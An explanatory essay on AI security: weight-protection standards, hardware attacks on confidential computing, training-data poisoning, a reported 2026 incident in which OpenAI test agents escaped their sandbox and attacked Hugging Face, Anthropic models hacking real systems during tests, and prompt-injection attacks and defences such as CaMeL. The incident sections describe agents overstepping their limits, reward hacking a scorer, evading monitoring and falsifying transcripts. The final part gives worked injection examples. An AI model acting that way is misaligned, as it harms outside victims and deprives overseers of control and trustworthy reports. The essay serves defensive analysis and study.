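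Signed programs leave another gap, because an intruder on the host may be able to combine operations that are harmless individually. For instance, one approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might send a block to the host as output. The draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no mechanism to prevent it. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations, and does not require the main processor to be trusted. Developers could instead merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks. They could do this without the chip makers, but it may complicate their own work. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either approach is practical for training or for research that looks inside a model.

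In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven, Georgia Tech and other institutions published three attacks that show how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail target the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors. In each, the attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000.

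WireTap and TEE.fail exploited memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and eventually work out secret keys. TEE.fail recovered keys used for attestation, used them to make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and showed that this also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's accelerators. An owner who trusted the forged attestation would send the weights to an unprotected machine.

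All three attacks require physical access to the machine, so they are a small worry for a company that mainly fears hackers on the internet, but a large one for a company that fears a state and rents computers in someone else's building. A spy working as a technician could bring the equipment in a bag. Confidential computing can supplement guarded rooms at SL5, but on present hardware it can't replace them.

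Cryptography can keep a model's weights hidden even from the chip that runs it. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) describes methods for doing this, but they require much more computation, and physical attacks remain possible.

### A secure module for weights

For models that serve the public, RAND suggested a hardware security module for weights, a device Ladish also had in mind. It would load a model's weights and answer prompts but have no command for releasing the weights, so an intruder who controlled every other computer in the company still could not copy them.

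Scaling the idea up is the difficult part, because the module would have to perform the model's enormous computations as well as store its weights. That would mean putting many accelerators inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with all the unsolved problems of confidential computing.

A fixed set of commands suits a finished model that only answers questions, but not training, which keeps changing the weights and during which researchers keep wanting new ways to inspect them. A developer could therefore combine the module and the air gap by training models in an isolated enclave and serving customers from modules. There is no known obstacle to this in principle, but someone still has to design the module.

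### Poisoned data and the limits of screening

An air-gapped developer still has to bring in outside data, including training text and code, and attackers may have poisoned any of it. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area, where automated detectors examine it and people review what the detectors flag. The developer also records which detector version checked which data, so that it can scan the data again when the detectors improve.

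Quarantine is ordinary security practice and easy enough to build, but the detector is a problem. According to the draft, the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and fully addressing the threat will take breakthroughs.

In October 2025, an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that a few bad documents can affect a large model despite the vast amount of text it reads. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues report training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more data for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

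The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever their input contained the trigger. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker therefore may not need more documents as models grow, but the defender has to search through more text to find them.

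If a detector catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 still gets 250 through. A detector meant to stop a state has to be close to perfect, and the state can keep testing its documents on similar detectors until some pass.

The experiment is less alarming in other respects, because gibberish is a crude and fairly harmless effect and the models were far smaller than frontier models. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to sabotage research or slip flaws into code, or that the habit would survive the further training developers give a model before using it. But we can no longer assume that size alone protects a model.

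Poisoning is a different problem from theft, but it can make theft easier. If a developer lets models review the code that enters a weight enclave, as companies increasingly might, a poisoned reviewer could let in a thief's program. The more security work a developer hands to its models, the more its protection against theft depends on a detector for poisoned models, which nobody knows how to build. For now, a developer can avoid this by keeping people in charge of what runs next to the weights. A fixed cap on outgoing data, enforced by hardware, also helps because a poisoned model cannot raise it.

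### What only governments can supply

A developer can build shielded rooms and buy encryption devices, but it cannot buy everything SL5 requires. When a company vets its staff, it can use only sources it may lawfully consult, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state that places spies. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff. Overcoming these limits would take new legal authority or a government contract that includes official clearances.

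Only the government and its contractors can use the strongest NSA-certified encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories. The government has also kept some of its anti-tamper technology to itself. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, and a company cannot raise an army to defend itself.

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme of two to three years to fill these gaps. Sella Nevo also led RAND's report on weights. The White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. Among other things:

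- The NSA and the US cybersecurity agency would give developers better methods for auditing their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on automated rewriting of insecure software and on proofs that programs are correct.
- Government laboratories would share anti-tamper technology, and research agencies would pay for accelerators that resist physical attack.
- Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials, the kind of test Ladish had asked for.
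- The intelligence agencies would warn developers about planned operations and speed up clearances for key staff.

The most expensive item is an SL5 data centre. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and small pilots that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility and not leave it to business decisions. Who should pay depends on the companies' incentives.

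Little on Nevo's list resembles fundamental science, apart from some ambitious hardware research and proofs for very large programs. Leading developers' code can run to billions of lines, and no proofs exist on that scale. The rest of the list depends mostly on money, law and coordination between agencies. That supports Ladish's view of the problem, including the claim that companies won't solve it alone.

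### Whether it can be ready in time

RAND said in 2024 that some SL5 measures might take years. If the whole effort took about five years from then, it would finish in 2029. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart aimed to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years, or by mid-2028. The date in the draft standard is now 2028 or 2029. Nevo's sprint would take about as long once it began, though its full-scale data centres could easily take longer because they come after a study and a pilot.

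The dates are close together partly because they are targets for being able to switch to SL5, rather than for operating at it. Both the task force and Nevo want developers to be able to switch quickly if they decide they need to. The draft allows six months for this. This is a sensible way to avoid slowing research before the danger is clear, but somebody has to recognise the danger half a year ahead, and the buildings, vetted staff and right chips must already be in place.

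Even these dates may be too late for the draft's intended defender. The draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive estimated in January 2026 that AI might build its own successor within one to two years. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the home page of the same Institute for Security and Technology project, says SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research on the default path.

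Chips are the hardest part to speed up, because security features take years to develop and have to go into an accelerator's design before the manufacturer finalises it. A developer that wants SL5 accelerators in 2029 has to agree on the requirements with chip makers well before then, and it will be starting from roughly SL3.

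## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Ladish had discussed this kind of intruder on AXRP two years earlier, and several of the defences he recommended were missing or weak in this case.

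Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* points out that the models stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands on other people's machines. The incident was therefore not a theft of weights, and "escape" describes it only loosely.

### The test and the barriers around it

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Developers use such tests to learn how much a model could help a hacker before they release it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage.

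With the filters off, safety depended on the environment the agents ran in. Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off workspace on a shared computer, and separate network controls kept it from connecting directly to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package service, built on Artifactory, that fetched packages from the internet for them. A separate tool monitored the research network for signs of intrusion.

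In a talk on 1 July, reported by the news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for using microVMs as agents' workspaces. These are small virtual machines that each have their own operating-system kernel, so an agent that takes over its own machine does not automatically control the computer underneath. Bhardwaj warned that a powerful model might try to take over its system in an overzealous attempt to help. OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for this kind of research work only on 20 July, so some of it had presumably run without them. But stronger workspaces would not have closed off the package service, which the agents were allowed to use and which had its own internet connection.

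### The warnings and the decision to go on

The problem began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and agents were soon using the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

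| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | The monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
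| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | It rebuilt the service, closed the known flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual use of the service's credentials | It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. By then two groups inside the company had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about it. They handled the July compromise much like an ordinary break-in. Their staff revoked credentials, repaired the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. That might have been enough against an outside hacker, but the intrusion came from agents in OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI restarted the test.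 Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Staff may also have had too much data to review. Shostack + Associates quotes a news report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it often runs several evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. According to The Stack, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

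### What the agents reached

The agents soon had a new message board. About 1,200 agents had used it by the end of 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

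The models got in using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran unauthorised code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. During the attack, they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and used it as a base.

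The damage was smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

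Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the break-in to the police. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines.

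Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

By then, other agents had attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked machines) and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. According to OpenAI's timeline, they did this more than two and a half hours after that tool had raised the alarm.

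Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, paid for much of the clean-up. The break-in also had consequences for OpenAI. The company paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena.

### Missing practice and unknown flaws

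OpenAI had not applied standard remedies for much of what went wrong. For example, many workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential, contrary to the principle of least privilege. The agents could use that credential to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

Agents inside the sandboxes (the isolated test environments) could also reach the service, which had a path to the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this was unnecessary because agents could have asked an operator outside the sandbox to put a package in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. The SL5 draft's staging area for outside data relies on a similar separation.

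Detection also failed, although OpenAI already used other models to monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the tests in question. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. On 19 July, the agents also took over one of OpenAI's machines through an already public Linux flaw that an update might have closed.

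The agents also used several zero-days, some in Artifactory, the package service, and some in Hugging Face's software. No checklist could have listed these flaws, and OpenAI's sandbox tests missed the ones in Artifactory. But a security plan can account for unknown flaws, as RAND's levels do from SL3 upward. If the package service had not been connected to the internet, a zero-day in it would have given the agents control of the packages but would not have let them reach Hugging Face.

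### Why barriers have to fail separately

Defence in depth depends on the barriers failing independently. If a system has three independent barriers and an attacker gets past each one time in 20, the attacker gets past all three one time in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if a credential stored behind the first barrier opens the other two, the attacker gets past all three one time in 20, and the second and third barriers add no protection.

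OpenAI's package service undermined several barriers in this way. It was part of the boundary between the agents and the internet, but the agents could also exchange messages through it, so they were no longer isolated from one another. The monitoring tool was also not fully separate from the network it monitored, since the agents obtained credentials for its sensors.

Hugging Face had the same weakness. *Every credential was a read*, a blog post by the security vendor Delinea, quotes Hugging Face's finding that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere", meaning it gave full control of every cluster. Dividing servers into clusters can't contain a break-in if one credential opens them all. Hugging Face's detection system correctly pieced the attack together but failed to escalate it.

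Even a one-in-8,000 chance of success is less reassuring against agents than against people. If 1,200 agents each made one independent attempt at those odds, the chance of at least one success would be about 14%. With 20,000 agents, it would be about 92%. The true figures should be lower because copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so their attempts are not independent. But each agent can try many times, and these agents told one another what had worked.

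### Negligence or a new kind of attacker

Many security professionals saw the break-in as a failure of basic controls. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams points out that OpenAI's security team knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add the monitoring that would have caught them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, also of IANS, thinks the published details make OpenAI look worse because they reveal so many missing controls.

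SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* describes a panel that came to a similar view. Joshua Wright found no new technique in the attack and judged the agents well below the best human hackers. Ciaran Martin considered the incident a failure of testing and containment, involving engineering and governance problems that people can fix. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to calling the models rogue because people had decided to switch off the safeguards.

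OpenAI accepts part of this. It says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But it argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated operation needs continuous direction from people, who can attend to only a limited number of things at once. Agents can pursue many routes in parallel and build on each other's discoveries. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that no language model had shown this much autonomy in a cyber operation before. On the SANS panel, Rich Mogull called this swarming the one new behaviour.

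Both sides stand to gain from their interpretation. OpenAI looks less careless if the attacker was of a new kind, and several of the critics work for firms that sell security products or training. The dates support the critics. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package service to move through the network, and on 5 July they found that somebody had taken it over. Keeping the tests switched off until they understood why did not require a new theory of attackers. This was also OpenAI's second failure in two months to apply a known control, after the TanStack attack in May.

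OpenAI's argument is stronger when applied to future incidents. These agents were noisy, partly because nobody had told them to be stealthy, and they still went unrecognised for days. A hacker could instruct similar agents to avoid detection. The controls that OpenAI lacked would probably have contained these agents, but they might not contain more capable ones.

### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. The three models behaved differently, according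 to the news site CyberScoop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that they were real but dismissed them, taking the year 2026 on the system clock as proof of a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. The measure missing at Anthropic, disconnecting the network and checking that it was disconnected, was even more basic than the one missing at OpenAI.

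### Which repairs can anyone check?

OpenAI responded with mostly familiar security repairs and with changes to how it trains its models. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and is hardening, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) or in evaluations. Responders are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

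Testers can check most of this directly. They can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, count how many workloads share a credential, or set off an alert at three in the morning and time the response. OpenAI plans to have its own models run such tests continuously, because a change that looks harmless can create a vulnerability at any time. The old sandbox had also passed its tests, so passing does not rule out another unknown flaw. But testers can simulate an attacker exploiting such a flaw by giving themselves full control of one service and seeing how far they get.

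The alignment findings are harder to turn into tests. OpenAI traces much of the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, or earning the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

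The agents made the incident worse by persisting with tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. ExploitGym has 198 such tasks out of 898, and some may be impossible. They were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, because they expected it to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

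Engineering can fix some of this. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks from a benchmark, although it says that it can't guarantee that every task in a large training run is solvable. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. But a hundredth of 700 attackers is still seven, and one may be enough if it can tell the others what worked. The test also measures only behaviour that OpenAI already knows about.

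A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use, while a network block works whether or not the model knows it is being tested. In September, Anthropic reported on a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Each time, the model had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how far the result would carry over to real systems.

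Testers can verify that a chain-of-thought monitor is running and that its alerts reach someone, but its value depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing and on the records being accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

Someone with access to the systems can check the security repairs much more easily than the changes in training. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and outsiders still depend largely on the company's account of them.

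## Prompt injection: agents that obey text they read

In a prompt injection, an outsider gives an agent orders by planting them in text that the agent reads while working for somebody else. The break-in at Hugging Face was different because no outsider told OpenAI's agents to do it.

Suppose Anna has an assistant that can read her mail, open her files and send messages. She asks it to send Dana the document requested in Dana's last email. Dana wants the spring price list, but below her request she has forwarded a message from a stranger. The message includes white text on a white background telling the assistant to first send Anna's tax return to another address. The assistant puts Anna's request and the whole email into one prompt. If it treats the stranger's text as an instruction, the stranger can get the tax return without a password or a zero-day exploit, because Anna has already given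 the assistant access to her files and outbox.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a working attack that OpenAI found on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. An email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. Attackers can also plant such instructions in attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and almost any web page.

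### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases have long had a very similar flaw. A website might build commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, by inserting a visitor's text into a template. A visitor who typed SQL where the form expected a name could make the database run it, and so read or change other people's records. The solution is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it. The database fixes the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes into the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

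*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a family of flaws in which commands and data travel through the same channel. Programmers fixed SQL injection, another flaw in this family, by changing how queries were built so that input could no longer act as a command, not by getting better at spotting malicious input.

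SQL's grammar lets a database tell a command from a value, but a language model receives Anna's instructions and the stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to give Anna's words priority, but the markers are only more tokens, and the right wording may overcome the training. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably separated instructions from data.

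In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. He compared it instead to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with higher ones into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C called language models "inherently confusable", so their owners can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job. He also advised buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

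David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent fix. Narisetty and colleagues base their paper on the same comparison. The disagreement matters little in practice, since both would put the barrier in ordinary software outside the model.

OpenAI likewise wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees are hard to give. Fortune (2025) reported this statement alongside research in which Brave, a rival browser company, warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. The comparison with scams slightly understates the risk, because a fraudster has to persuade each victim separately, while many thousands of people may use the same model, and a message that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the others.

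### Training and filtering

One way to defend an agent is to make it less likely to obey planted instructions. Developers train the model to ignore them, mark outside text as data, or have a second model screen the text first.

OpenAI has automated much of this work for Atlas. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to act as the attacker. This model drafts a hostile message, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the message, repeating the process several times. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked, and by December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a version trained this way.

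Such training lowers the success rate of each attempt, but an attacker can make many attempts. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a defence blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance at 1%, the defence must let through no more than about one attempt in 10,000. If the attacker makes 10,000 attempts, which is easy to do by email, the limit falls to about one in a million.

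Real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on coding agents, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The last figure matches the one above by coincidence. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets evidently resist most of what an attacker tries, so the formula is too pessimistic, but attackers with a hundred attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

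A low success rate may also reflect weak attacks. Many researchers test a defence on a fixed list of hostile messages written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted its attacks to each defence. The team tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For one model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selection of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while more than 500 participants in a competition succeeded, between them, in all of the scenarios.

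Nasr and colleagues gave themselves large computing resources and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which is more than a fraudster would usually have. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who learns only whether a message worked and gets six rounds to improve it. When PIGuard, a filter built to catch injections, protected an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adapted one succeeded 28% of the time. The adapted attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model.

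Training seems to help against familiar attacks. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any added defence. But the model may have learned little more than to recognise this attack, and Ma and colleagues warn that such recognition makes every defence added to the model look good.

Filters also remove text the agent needs. In Ma and colleagues' tests with no attacker present, PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, cut the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. The loss was larger in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), whose tests included harmless instructions of the kind real web pages contain, such as a request to log in before paying. An agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a filter, 10% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI.

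An attack's success depends heavily on what the user asks for. Against undefended GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 43% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, and 88% of the time when the request left the choice of action to the text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker can then write the planted instruction as one more item on the list, which is hard for a filter to detect because it looks like exactly what the user asked for.

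### Treating the model as untrusted

The alternative is to assume that a hostile message will sometimes fool the model and to limit what the model can then do. This is access control, whose main principles date from the 1970s and include least privilege and the reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof program that checks every action against a policy. David C relays a simple version from the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. While Anna's assistant reads a stranger's message, it should be able to do only what she would let the stranger do.

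CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies these principles to a whole agent. Based on the description of its parts in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), it would handle Anna's request in the following steps.

1. *Plan from the trusted request.* A planning model sees Anna's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find Dana's last email, ask which document she wants, fetch that document, and send it to Dana's address in Anna's address book.
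2. *Read in quarantine.* A second model reads the email. It has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, in this case the name of a document. The planner never sees the answer.
3. *Label the data.* Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The document's name carries the label "from Dana's email", and the tax return carries the label "Anna only".
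4. *Check each action.* Before the software sends anything, it compares the labels with a policy for that tool. For example, a file may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The stranger asked the assistant to send the tax return to another address, but the plan contains no such step, and nothing in the email can add one. The stranger's line might still trick the quarantined model into answering "tax return" instead of "price list". The software would then fetch the wrong file, and the policy would block the message because Dana isn't allowed to read that file. These protections don't depend on a model recognising the attack, so rewording it doesn't help the stranger.

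A cleverer stranger could get the quarantined model to name a different file that Dana is allowed to read, and Dana would then receive the wrong document. A stricter policy prevents this. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses any action that depends on untrusted data. Under that policy, Anna would have to approve even the price list, because its name came from an email.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, probably from an earlier version of the work. Even at that rate, the drop in completed tasks and the extra tokens are modest drawbacks,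 given that CaMeL provides a guarantee no filter can offer.

### What gets past CaMeL

CaMeL trusts whatever Anna types. If she pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the planner reads it as hers.

CaMeL also protects only the agent's actions. If Anna asks for a summary of her mail, a hostile message can make the summary false, perhaps by claiming that a supplier has a new bank account. Anna then sends the money there herself. CaMeL's stated aims exclude this kind of harm.

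Information can leak without passing through any labelled value. Suppose a program visits a web page once for each unit of a secret number. Each visit is harmless and the policy allows it, but the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system. Many have known remedies, such as capping the number of repetitions, but each makes the system slower or more complicated.

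The guarantee also depends on someone writing the right policies. A large company may have to maintain a policy for each of hundreds of tools, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) objects that work on such systems takes the policies as given. Labels can also be missing or lost. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES, a label-tracking system from Microsoft researchers, treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. *APEX* (2026) points out that labels tracked through an agent's work have to stay attached when the model summarises or rephrases the data.

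When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. If it asks too often, people learn to click "yes" without reading. An attacker then only has to get the user to approve a harmful action, and users, like agents, can be tricked into misusing their authority.

### Six designs for narrower agents

Several of CaMeL's developers also contributed to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which describes six simpler designs. Each enforces the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

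| Design | How an assistant would work | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through outside text, because the model does not read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any mail | Change the content of a message the user asked for |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each message and gives, say, a yes or no | Get its own message misclassified |
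| Dual model | A planner passes the reader's answers along without seeing them | Corrupt those answers |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in the data the model retrieves |

The designs suit some jobs much better than others. A shop's chatbot that only has to find an order or link to the password page can use an action selector and remain almost as useful. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that planning first would rarely reduce usefulness, since strangers' messages should seldom decide which actions the assistant takes. But a hostile email could still make the assistant search for confidential details and hide them in its reply in invisible characters,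 which even a user who read the draft carefully could miss.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can be reliably guaranteed safe. Each of their designs makes the agent safer by making it less general.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo favors designs that plan first. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as purchases where the shop emails a login code halfway through. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on these tasks, but it completed none of them with any of the four models tested.

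That zero is partly due to the test's design. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, and they told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, as such systems normally would in doubtful cases. Real office work would also include tasks that a fixed plan handles well. But people buy agents largely to handle what they cannot spell out beforehand, and a design that had scored 77% scored zero on that kind of work.

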